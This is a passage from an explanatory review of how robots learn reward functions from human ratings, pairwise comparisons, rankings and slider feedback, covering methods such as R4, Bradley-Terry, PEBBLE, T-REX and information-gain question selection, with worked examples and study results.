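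The number of classes also matters. One of the researchers rated clips of a simulated running robot using two to eight classes, and the robot learned better with three to seven than with two or eight. With too many classes, it is hard to say what each one means. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) varied how strict a simulated rater was and found that this affected how well the robot learned the same task.

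White and colleagues also had 20 non-experts train simulated robots. Each spent 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips. On the two tasks with a built-in measure of performance, ratings worked about as well as comparisons or better. Participants found rating less demanding and made 14.0 ratings a minute, against 8.7 comparisons. But each comparison involves two clips, so they judged more clips per minute when comparing (about 17).

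### R4: learning from ranks

A drawback of class boundaries is that training tends to pull all the clips in a class towards the middle of its range, even if the user thinks some "good" motions are much better than others. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, avoid this with a method called R4, short for Ranked Return Regression for RL, which has no boundaries. Each training step works as follows:

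1. Draw one trajectory at random from each class that the user has used.
2. Predict the return of each trajectory with the current reward model.
3. Rank the trajectories by predicted return, with 0 for the lowest.
4. Average the squared differences between these ranks and the user's ratings, and adjust the reward model to reduce that average.

Kharyal and colleagues give an example with three trajectories that the user rated 1, 2 and 0. If the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

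((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 = 2/3

The loss falls to zero when the model swaps the first and third trajectories. Ordinary ranks change only in jumps, so a small adjustment to the model usually leaves them unchanged and doesn't show which direction would reduce the loss. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which vary smoothly with the returns. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, while one set of soft ranks is 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

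Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward function minimises this loss if and only if it agrees with the ratings, meaning that it gives every trajectory in a higher class a higher return than every trajectory in a lower class. The theorem assumes that the user never puts a trajectory in the wrong class, that the reward model can represent the user's reward function, and that the ranks are exact. A second version allows small errors in the ranks, but not in the ratings.

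The theorem does not guarantee that R4 finds the user's own reward function. Suppose the two weights add up to 1, and the careful user rates the detour "good" and the straight path "bad". Any clearance weight above about 0.45 agrees with those ratings, so the solution set includes 0.5 as well as the user's true weight of 0.8. To narrow the set, the robot needs more ratings, of motions that distinguish between these candidates.

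Kharyal and colleagues analyze noisy ratings less completely, leaving out the randomness in drawing trajectories. They find that the loss pulls each predicted rank towards the average rating the trajectory would receive. R4 can therefore recover the right order from inconsistent ratings, as long as better trajectories get higher ratings on average.

In simulation, they tested R4 on six tasks against White and colleagues' method and three methods that learn from comparisons, including PEBBLE. The table shows the average final return under each task's built-in reward, where higher is better:

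| Task | R4 | White and colleagues | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Walker, stand | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah, run | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walk | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Quadruped, run | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, stand | 537 | 5 | 30 |

R4's lead was statistically significant in every task except the two with the quadruped, where White and colleagues' method did about equally well. However, the simulated rater was unusually good. It never made mistakes, and for the walking task it used 16 classes at first and then 10. In a separate test, Kharyal and colleagues simulated errors by moving some of the ratings up or down by one class. R4 did about as well with 80 percent of its ratings altered as White and colleagues' method did with 10 percent altered.

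### Eight people and their scales

Kharyal and colleagues then collected ratings from eight people. Seven rated clips of a simulated arm reaching for a target, and six rated clips of a one-legged robot hopping forward. The raters chose how many classes to use and could replay or skip clips. The researchers trained reward models on 100 ratings per person for each task. On the hopping task, the average final return was 1,410 with R4 and 724 with White and colleagues' method. R4 was also significantly better at reaching.

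Participants used between 4 and 12 classes, even though everyone had read the same guidance on what counted as good behaviour. Some put only one clip in a class. R4 draws from every class at each step, so that clip appears in every draw, and one careless rating can have a large influence.

People also often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns under the built-in reward. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that human ratings capture preferences that the built-in reward lacks, but inconsistent rating would produce the same pattern, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations. If they are right, this weakens the main result, because the researchers measured success by the built-in reward and not by whether participants liked what the robot learned.

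Participants reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers added the workload survey partway through the study, so the first three participants did not complete it. Rating seems easy from these responses, but the study cannot show whether it is easier than comparing because nobody gave comparisons. Seven of the eight participants had a background in computing or AI.

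### When a rater's standards shift

A person's cutpoints can move during a session. Someone who has just watched the arm knock over the laptop may call the straight path "good", then "neutral" after seeing the detour. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists presentation-order bias, poor calibration and inconsistency between annotators among the weaknesses of numerical scores. White and colleagues expect fatigue and wandering attention to have similar effects.

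Rising standards are especially harmful because they can hide the robot's progress. Suppose the user starts with cutpoints at −1 and 1, and the robot's motions have a return of 0.5. Later the returns rise to 1.5 and the cutpoints to 0 and 2. The chances of "bad", "neutral" and "good" are the same as before, so a robot that assumes fixed cutpoints detects no improvement. Similarly, people in the dog-training experiments scolded a step that they had praised when the dog was doing worse. R4's tolerance of noise doesn't solve this problem, because if standards rise fast enough, better motions no longer get higher ratings on average.

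One response is to let the scale change. In the R4 study, participants who had already used their lowest rating could add a lower one for a worse clip. In its simulations, R4 started with fine distinctions between poor motions and later merged them into one class. This adapts the scale to the current range of behaviour but does not correct old ratings that the person would no longer give.

In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) let users revise their old scores, so a change of standards doesn't have to leave contradictory data. Their interface shows each new motion beside four earlier ones and the scores the user gave them. Two of the four have predicted returns similar to the new motion's, and two follow similar paths. In a small test, people used about 300 scores to train a simulated arm to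 press a button.

Their method also gives less weight to small differences. It compares each pair of scored motions and treats the higher-scored one as better, with a confidence that increases with the gap. A one-point gap on the 0 to 10 scale gives 94 percent confidence, and a five-point gap gives 99 percent. With scripted teachers in place of people, the robot learned style as well as success from the scores. One teacher's scores favored pressing the button from above with the tip of the gripper, the other's favored using the gripper's side, and the robot learned both.

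### What a score adds to a comparison

Users can show through ratings that every motion on offer is bad, whereas a comparison shows only which one is less bad. Low ratings therefore give the robot a reason to keep searching, though they don't change which motion it should choose from the set, because adding the same amount to every return leaves the order intact. White and colleagues argue that a robot without this information is more likely to settle for a mediocre policy, because it cannot tell how far its behavior is from what the user wants.

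Some methods that learn from ratings lose this information. R4 numbers the classes from zero, so it would learn the same reward whether the user sorted the clips into "awful", "poor" and "mediocre" or into "good", "very good" and "excellent". The ordered logit model keeps the level of the ratings in its cutpoints, and can estimate the chance that the user would call a new motion good.

Scores also place every motion on a common scale. In Liu and colleagues' method, 300 scores yield 44,850 pairs, although the pairs are not independent, since one wrong score affects 299 of them. But when two motions are in the same class, the robot cannot learn from their ratings which is better. White and colleagues suggest using ratings first, to find roughly the right behaviour, and then comparisons to refine it. Another compromise is a slider on which the user marks how strongly they prefer one motion to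 another, as in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021).

Whether scores or comparisons give the better estimate depends largely on how noisy each is. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments on a variety of tasks in which individual scores were often much noisier than individual comparisons. A comparison carries less information than a score, so it has to be sufficiently less noisy to give the better estimate. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) derives the condition under which comparisons are better when people give equal numbers of each. For large enough samples, the better choice depends on the two noise levels and on how widely the items can differ in quality, but not on the number of items or judgments.

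## How does a robot learn from comparisons and rankings?

When a user compares two motions, they only say which is better. There is no rating scale, so the robot has no cutpoints to estimate. It works out the weights from a series of these choices, each of which narrows down what the weights could be.

### Cutting the space of weights

Suppose that motion A keeps the mug well clear of the laptop but is slow, with a clearance of 3 and a speed of 1. Motion B is the reverse, with a clearance of 1 and a speed of 3. If the user picks A and never makes mistakes, A's return must be at least as high as B's:

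weights · (features of A − features of B) ≥ 0

The difference in features is 2 for clearance and −2 for speed, so this user must care about clearance at least as much as about speed. If the two weights are positive and add up to 1, the clearance weight lies between 0.5 and 1.

Another pair can narrow this range. Suppose motion C has 1 unit more clearance than motion D but 3 units less speed. If the user picks C, the clearance weight must be at least 0.75. If they pick D, it lies between 0.5 and 0.75.

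The same reasoning works with any number of features. Each set of weights is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The points where A and B have equal returns form a flat boundary through the origin, which is a line for two features, a plane for three and a hyperplane for more. The user's answer rules out the weights on one side of the boundary and leaves those on the other, called a half-space. If the robot limits only the length of the weight vector, the possible weights fill a ball around the origin, and the first answer removes exactly half of it. Later answers can cut the remainder unevenly, so the robot learns faster if it chooses pairs that split the remainder more evenly. Ten even cuts would leave about a thousandth of the ball.

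### Adding noise with the Bradley-Terry model

Real users sometimes pick the worse motion, so the robot should treat the boundary as gradual. The Bradley-Terry model, which is the noisy-rational model for two options, does this. It can be written so that only the difference in features appears:

P(user picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × weights · (features of A − features of B)))

For weights on the boundary, the probability is 0.5. It approaches 1 deep inside A's half-space and 0 deep inside B's.

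Suppose the robot at first considers three kinds of user equally likely and assumes that β = 1. The table shows how its beliefs change after the user picks A, and again after the user makes the equivalent choice in a second pair with the same difference in features.

| User | Weights on clearance and speed | Return of A | Return of B | P(picks A) | Belief after one answer | Belief after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
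| Careful | 0.8 and 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Balanced | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Hurried | 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

For the first update, the robot multiplies each prior belief of 1/3 by the probability that the corresponding user would pick A. This gives 0.256, 0.167 and 0.077, and the robot divides each by their sum, 0.5, to get the new beliefs. The first answer doesn't change the belief in the balanced user, because this user's 0.50 probability of picking A equals the average over all three users. After that answer, the robot's predicted probability of A rises to 0.60, above the balanced user's 0.50, so a second choice of A lowers its belief in the balanced user too.

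The robot needs seven answers of this kind in a row before it is 95 percent sure that the user is careful. If it had assumed β = 5, it would have put the chance of a hurried user at 0.2 percent after one answer. That estimate is far too low if the user is less reliable than β = 5 implies.

If the user picks A the first time and the equivalent of B the second time, the robot's beliefs become 0.29, 0.41 and 0.29. The most likely user is now the balanced one, who would find both choices difficult. The robot would reach the same conclusion if a careful person and a hurried person had each answered once, even though neither is balanced.

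### Rankings as repeated choices

The model extends to rankings if the robot assumes that people build a ranking by repeatedly choosing the best option left. The user picks the best of all the motions, then the best of the rest, and so on. For three motions in the order A, C, B, the probability is

P(A, C, B) = P(A is picked from A, B and C) × P(C is picked from B and C)

Each factor comes from the noisy-rational model. Statisticians call this the Plackett-Luce model. Suppose that C is now a compromise with a clearance of 2 and a speed of 2. For the careful user, the two factors are 0.54 and 0.65, so the ranking has a probability of 0.35. For the balanced user it is 0.17, and for the hurried user 0.06. Starting again from equal beliefs, different answers have these effects:

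| Answer | Careful | Balanced | Hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| A is the best of the three | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| The order is A, C, B | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The robot learns hardly more here from a choice of the best of three than from a comparison of A with B, but it learns noticeably more from a full ranking. A ranking of three motions implies three comparisons (A over C, C over B and A over B). If the robot treated these as independent answers, it would be overconfident and give the careful user a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.61.

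Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) used this model in *Improving through Interaction*. Their 14 participants taught a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small tabletop robot to make expressive gestures. They ranked only three motions at a time, to limit the load on their memory. Nobody had to list the features of a good handover, because a neural network compressed each recorded motion into four numbers and the robot learned weights for those.

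Similar motions were harder to rank. One algorithm sampled motions near its current estimate of what the user liked, and participants gave it 4.87 for ease of use on a scale from 0 to 8. A version that spread the motions further apart scored 5.50.

### Saying how much better

A user who picks A may find it slightly better than B or far better. Nils Wilde and colleagues, in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let people show the difference with a slider that runs from −1 (a strong preference for B) through 0 (no preference) to 1 (a strong preference for A). A user who makes no errors would place it at

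slider position = (return of A − return of B) / (α × largest gap)

Values below −1 or above 1 count as the nearest end of the slider. The largest gap is the difference in return, according to this user, between the best and worst available motions. The saturation parameter α, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of that gap at which the user pushes the slider all the way. Suppose the careful user's largest gap is 2.4. The gap between A and B is 1.2, so this user moves the slider halfway, to 0.5, if α = 1, and all the way if α = 0.5.

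An answer between the two ends gives the robot an equation, whereas a choice gives it only an inequality. If the robot knows that α × largest gap is 2.4, a slider position of 0.5 means that

2 × (clearance weight) − 2 × (speed weight) = 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2

Because the weights add up to 1, the clearance weight must be 0.8. In general, the equation confines the weights to a hyperplane, while a choice only confines them to a half-space. An answer at the end of the slider also gives an inequality, but a stricter one than a choice does, because the gap must be at least α × largest gap, not just above zero. In practice, the robot doesn't know α or the largest gap, so it has to infer α together with the weights, and one answer is no longer enough to determine them.

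People are also imprecise with sliders, so the full model adds normally distributed noise to the position. After pilot tests, Wilde and colleagues set the noise's standard deviation to 0.35 for their user studies, which is large for a slider of length 2. A person who sets the slider to 0.5 could easily have meant anything from 0.15 to 0.85. In the example, this widens the estimate of the clearance weight from exactly 0.8 to a range of about 0.6 to 1, not much narrower than the range of 0.5 to 1 from an error-free choice. Wilde and colleagues suggest that the high noise may mean their model doesn't describe people accurately.

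Two online studies, with 18 and 14 people, compared the slider with choices that included an "about equal" option. Participants watched videos of a robot serving a drink and taught it their preferences about the drink, the speed and height of the motion, the position of a pan on the stove and whether the drink should pass over that pan. They gave ten answers with each method. In both studies, the robot predicted people's later answers significantly better after learning from the slider. This test may have favoured the slider, because the later answers were also slider positions.

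However, people's ratings of the motion the robot selected as best for them did not differ statistically significantly between the slider and choices in either study. They found choices slightly but significantly easier to give, and did not find the slider significantly more expressive.

Better estimates of the weights may not noticeably improve a robot's behaviour. In a simulated driving task with ten features, after 20 randomly selected questions, using the slider raised the similarity between the learned and true weights from 0.64 to 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. The return of the robot's chosen motion rose only from 94 to 97 percent of the best possible. Many sets of weights share the same best motion, so a robot can behave well without precise estimates of the weights.

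### Training a reward model on short clips

The methods so far need a short list of features, whether a designer or a neural network supplies it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead trained a reward model. Their system runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
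2. The system takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the resulting trajectories. A person picks the better clip, calls the two equal or says that they cannot compare them.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers collected so far.

The third process uses the Bradley-Terry model, with each clip's return equal to the sum of its predicted rewards. For each answer, the loss is

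loss = −log P(the clip that the person picked)

The loss is 0.11 if the model gave the person's choice a probability of 90 percent, and 2.30 if it gave 10 percent, in which case training changes the model much more. A tie counts half towards each clip, and the system discards pairs that the person couldn't compare. A single answer doesn't show which moment made a clip better, but over many answers the model learns to assign higher reward to moments that appear often in preferred clips and rarely in rejected ones.

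Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. In the plain Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the gap in return grows, but a person can press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. This assumption keeps the probability of either answer at or above 5 percent, which limits the effect of a single mistake.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, with mixed results. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour, without a hand-written reward function.

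The person has to keep making comparisons while the policy learns. When the researchers collected them all at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of comparisons by changing two parts of this process. Clips of a robot moving at random are hard to judge, so PEBBLE first lets the robot explore without asking for comparisons, rewarding it for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The predicted rewards of past experience also become outdated whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates them for all stored experience after each update. The policy can then keep learning from that experience.

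With 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher, PEBBLE matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. A reimplementation of the 2017 method did not match its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. In tests with human feedback, PEBBLE learned a backflip from only 50 comparisons. In both studies, the researchers themselves gave the feedback for the backflips, so the results don't show how many answers an ordinary user would need.

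PEBBLE could also learn a style of movement. A simulated two-legged robot trained on a standard hand-written reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg. After 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both legs.

### Outdoing the teacher with ranked demonstrations

A robot that learns from ranked demonstrations can perform better than any of them. Most methods for learning from demonstrations fit a reward function that makes the demonstrator seem close to optimal, so the robot also learns the demonstrator's faults. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which instead fits a reward function that explains the ranking. Suppose a user guides the arm past the laptop three times, with clearances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and ranks the attempts in that order, with the widest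 clearance best. A robot could infer that more clearance is better and try 0.8, which the user never managed to show.

T-REX trains a neural network with the same loss that Christiano and colleagues used. To get thousands of training examples from about a dozen demonstrations, it takes shorter segments from them and labels each pair by assuming that the segment from the better demonstration is better. Some of these labels are wrong, since a good demonstration can contain a bad moment. For most of the Atari games, the segment from the better demonstration had to start no earlier in the game than the other segment, which encourages a reward that increases as the game progresses.

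Brown and colleagues gave T-REX 12 recordings of a partly trained agent for each of eight Atari games, ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best recording in seven games. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best recording scored 32, and 587 in Enduro, where the best scored 84. It also beat the recordings in Pong, although its learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. In Hero, it scored 0 while the best recording scored 13,235, and the learned reward did not extrapolate well. The mug robot's reward could also extrapolate badly if the robot infers from three demonstrations that more clearance is always better, even when the mug is already a metre from the laptop.

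T-REX can learn from rankings that contain some errors. In a simulated hopping task, it tolerated errors in up to about 15 percent of pairs. When online workers compared the Atari recordings, their majority answers agreed with the true scores for 63 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

### From one network per task to pretrained models

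These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because by 2026 researchers could start from a general-purpose model instead of training a new one for every task. *Robometer* adapts a vision-language model with about four billion parameters, using more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot as well as videos of people.

The researchers generate the model's training comparisons without asking anyone to judge pairs. They pair a successful attempt with a failed one, or a video that matches the instruction with a video of another task. They also play part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and label the original as better. The model learns from these comparisons and from labels showing how far each successful attempt has progressed.

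Comparisons clearly improved the model's results in tests on new scenes. The researchers measured how well the model ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, on a scale from −1 to 1. A version trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and including failed attempts in the training data raised it to 0.64. In one test on a real arm, a policy that practised with the full model's rewards went from 20 to 85 percent success in at most 45 minutes, and people intervened only to reset the scene.

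These generated comparisons teach the model whether a robot is completing its task, but not which of two successful motions a particular person would prefer.

### What an answer is worth to the robot and costs the user

A choice between two motions can provide at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. Kharyal and colleagues cite this limit as one reason to prefer ratings. Most choices provide much less than one bit. In the example with three users, the first answer reduced the robot's uncertainty by about 0.15 bits, because the careful and hurried users often make mistakes at β = 1 and the balanced user is equally likely to choose either motion. A ranking of three motions could provide up to 2.6 bits, and a slider with 21 positions up to 4.4, but noise reduces the information they provide too.

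Much of the work for the user is watching the robot. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people took three to five seconds on average to compare two clips. Five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computing. Comparisons take longer with physical robots. Each handover in Dennler and colleagues' study lasted nine seconds, so a person would need three and a half hours just to watch 700 pairs once. Shorter clips would save time, but a clip that ends before the arm reaches the laptop doesn't show whether the mug will pass over it. Christiano and colleagues found that the robot learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame.

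The user has to watch both motions anyway, so moving a slider should add little time to each answer, and the robot can learn more from the answer. However, people found it easier to choose one motion, and they did not clearly prefer the motions the robot learned from the slider, so whether the slider is worth the extra effort depends on the user.

The number of answers a robot needs also depends on how much it has to learn. Wilde and colleagues' robot had only a handful of features to weigh, and ten answers per method were enough to produce useful predictions. Networks trained from scratch needed between 50 and several thousand answers. The mug robot could sensibly use a pretrained model to recognise a successful delivery and reserve the user's few answers for learning the trade-off between speed and clearance.

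## Which questions should the robot ask?

If a user will answer only ten questions about the mug, the robot usually learns more by choosing the pairs of motions carefully than by drawing them at random. Researchers call this active learning. Ideally, the robot would plan the whole series of questions, allowing for every possible answer, but that is computationally intractable in general. Instead, it picks the best next question, updates its posterior with the answer and repeats.

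### Removing volume

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had the robot ask the question that it expected to remove the most volume from the space of possible weights. If the user never makes mistakes, this means cutting the remaining weights in half. With a noisy user, no weights disappear completely, so the robot measures how much belief an answer removes. It multiplies its belief in each candidate by the probability that such a user would give that answer, and counts the drop in the total, before rescaling, as volume removed. Averaged over the possible answers, this gives

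volume removed = 1 − (sum over the answers of P(answer)²)

P(answer) is the probability the robot assigns to an answer. With two options, the score is highest, at 0.5, when the robot considers both answers equally likely. In a driving simulation, this method found the right reward function faster than methods that did not choose questions actively.

However, *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) showed that the best possible question by this measure is useless. Suppose the robot shows the same motion twice. The user can only pick at random, so the robot's belief in each of the careful, balanced and hurried users falls from 1/3 to 1/6. This removes half the total, the maximum score, but rescaling brings each belief back to 1/3, so the robot has learned nothing. The method works in practice only because the search tends to stop at a reasonable question before it finds this one.

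Questions with two different options can have nearly the same problem. If a robot's estimate of the user's preferred speed ranges from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal leads it to offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1. A correct answer would halve the range, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the highest information gain, which also takes into account how hard the question is for the user. The formula uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a choice between two options, where the user picks the first with probability p, the entropy is

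H = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. The information gain of a question is then

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward function)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will answer. The second is how uncertain the answer would remain if the robot knew the user's reward function, averaged over the robot's current beliefs about that function. A good question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the user can give with confidence. The first term minus the second is how much the robot expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward function.

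Take the earlier example, in which the careful, balanced and hurried users are equally likely and β = 1. They would pick the motion with a clearance of 3 and a speed of 1 over its reverse with probabilities of 0.77, 0.50 and 0.23. These average 0.50, so the first term is 1 bit. The users' own entropies are 0.78, 1 and 0.78 bits, which average 0.85, and the difference is the 0.15 bits mentioned earlier. Here is how this question compares with other pairs:

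| First motion (clearance, speed) | Second motion | Volume removed | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | User's average uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2.1, 1.9 | 1.9, 2.1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 6, 2 | 2, 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 3, 1 | 2, 4 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

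Volume removal gives the first four pairs the same score. It also ranks the identical pair above the last one, although the robot would learn something from the last pair. Information gain is highest for the pair with the widest differences, because careful and hurried users would rarely make a mistake on it. The balanced user would still choose at random, so even a pair of this kind with extremely wide differences would provide no more than 0.67 bits.

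Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods with 100 simulated users on each of four tasks, and information gain learned faster on all of them. They also recruited 15 people for simulated driving and tossing tasks and 12 for a task with a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. People found the information gain questions significantly easier in all three settings. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the final motion the robot learned from those questions. The researchers had asked them to rank the features beforehand to make their answers more consistent, so people without this preparation might give noisier answers.

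Letting users answer "about equal" partly fixes volume removal, because comparing two identical motions is then no longer the best question under that method. In simulations with this option, the robot still learned faster using information gain. However, information gain relies on the robot's user model to predict which questions are easy, so it can select poor questions if the model is wrong about what people find hard.

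### The cost of another question

A question can be informative and still not be worth the user's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop when every remaining question has a negative score. With a penalty of 0.2 bits per question, the robot would ask about the pair worth 0.39 bits but not the one worth 0.15. The penalty can reflect the time an answer takes or how hard the motions are to interpret, but the designer has to decide how to convert these into bits. In one of the paper's simulations, the penalty was smaller if the two motions differed mainly in one feature.

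The 2019 paper also claimed that picking one question at a time comes close to the best possible series of questions. Bıyık writes in the later thesis that information gain has no such guarantee. Questions fixed in advance have diminishing returns, but a particular answer can make a later question more valuable. For the same reason, a robot that looks only one question ahead can stop too early.

Choosing a question also takes time. In a study Bıyık describes, 15 people taught a Fetch robot partly through comparisons chosen by volume removal. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, and several participants complained about the wait. Another found it tricky to work out what the comparisons were about. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of how people teach household robots about objects, cites an experiment in which a robot's questions improved its learning but did not significantly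 reduce the time people spent teaching.

### Why the robot can seem not to improve

Another drawback of information gain is that the user can answer many questions and still see mediocre motions, a problem that gets worse as the robot learns. The robot is most uncertain about the answer when all the options have the same return under its current estimate. Once that estimate is nearly right, the options are about equally good for the user too, and often none of them is very good. Suppose the robot has almost settled on the careful user's weights. It might show a motion with clearance 3 and speed 1 beside one with clearance 2 and speed 5. Both have a return of 2.6, even if the robot could already produce a motion with clearance 6 and speed 2, which has a return of 5.2.

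Dennler and colleagues explain this geometrically. In their basic simulations, the possible motions fill a ball, and their returns run from −1 on one side to 1 on the other. Motions with equal returns lie on a flat slice through the ball. Information gain also favours options that are far apart, and the widest slice passes through the centre, where the return is 0. The robot therefore keeps showing motions halfway between the best and the worst.

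The robot can instead search directly for motions the user likes. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, repeatedly samples motions, has the user rank them and moves the search towards the highest-ranked ones. The motions improve, but they also become so similar that people struggle to rank them.

### Combining information with improvement

Dennler and colleagues combine the two ideas in an algorithm called CMA-ES-IG, where IG stands for information gain. Each round works as follows:

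1. Draw many candidate points from a normal distribution over the features. Its mean marks the centre of the search, and its covariance sets how far the search extends in each direction.
2. Sort the candidates into as many clusters as there are options to show, and take the centre of each cluster. This keeps the options distinct. When the robot has a library of recorded motions, it shows the closest match to each centre.
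3. Ask the user to rank the options.
4. Update the posterior over the user's weights, using the Plackett-Luce ranking model.
5. Move the mean towards the options that the user ranked highly, and widen the search in directions that seem to lead to better ones.

The rounds continue until the user is satisfied. Despite its name, the algorithm no longer calculates information gain, because the clustering is a substitute that takes less computation. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier version that defined the step as a search for the most informative set among the candidates and approximated that search in a similar way.

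In the simulations, 100 artificial users each ranked four options 30 times. The table shows accuracy and quality, each averaged over the session. Accuracy is the similarity between the estimated and true weights, where 1 is a perfect match. Quality is the average true return of the options shown, where 0 is the middle of the range.

| Number of features | Accuracy: information gain | Accuracy: CMA-ES | Accuracy: CMA-ES-IG | Quality: information gain | Quality: CMA-ES | Quality: CMA-ES-IG |
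|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

With few features, information gain gives the more accurate estimate, but the options it offers never improve. With 16 or more, CMA-ES-IG does better on both measures. With 32 features, it chooses a question in about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6.3 seconds for information gain. Its advantage in quality held in four more realistic simulations, in which the robot learned preferences about landing a spacecraft, driving, a robot's face and a robot's voice.

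The researchers then compared the methods in their 14-person study, which used a JACO2 arm for the handovers and a robot called Blossom for the gestures. Everyone used all three methods on both robots. Participants rated how much the robot had adapted to them and how easy it was to teach, both from 0 to 8. They also ranked the methods, with 2 points for the best and 0 for the worst.

| Method | Adapted to the user | Ease of use | Average rank score |
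|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

People felt that the robot adapted significantly more with CMA-ES-IG than with CMA-ES or information gain, and they ranked CMA-ES-IG significantly higher overall. They also found it significantly easier to use than CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain. These results fit the idea that distinct options make ranking easy and visible improvement makes teaching feel worthwhile.

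The study measured people's impressions, because nobody can observe their true weights directly. The arm's motions had four features and Blossom's had six. The simulations suggest that information gain learns more accurately in this range, so the participants may have preferred a method that learned their weights slightly less accurately. Because there were so few participants, Dennler and colleagues pooled the results from the two robots, and it is unclear whether the preference would hold for the arm alone. All the participants were university students, whereas the people who would benefit most from assistive robots often have limited mobility.

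### Asking about what the person taught badly

The information gain formula relies on the robot's uncertainty to indicate what it still needs to learn. This fails if the robot is confident but wrong, as it can be about distance from the person when the coffee demonstrations focused mainly on the laptop. The robot then wastes its first questions correcting the mistake.

Merker and colleagues correct the robot's beliefs before it asks anything. They first sort the features into three groups. To find the poorly taught ones, they use a test from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, which is based on how much the features vary in the demonstrations. To find irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple on the table, they ask a language model ten times whether a typical person would consider the feature necessary for the task, and go by the majority.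 The robot then edits its beliefs, which it stores as a normal distribution, to form a corrected prior:

- For well-taught features, it keeps the estimated weights and its confidence in them.
- For poorly taught features, it discards the estimates and starts again with no opinion.
- For irrelevant features, it holds the weights close to zero, more firmly if more of the language model's votes agree.

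Most of the uncertainty is now about the poorly taught features, so information gain selects questions about them without any change to the formula.

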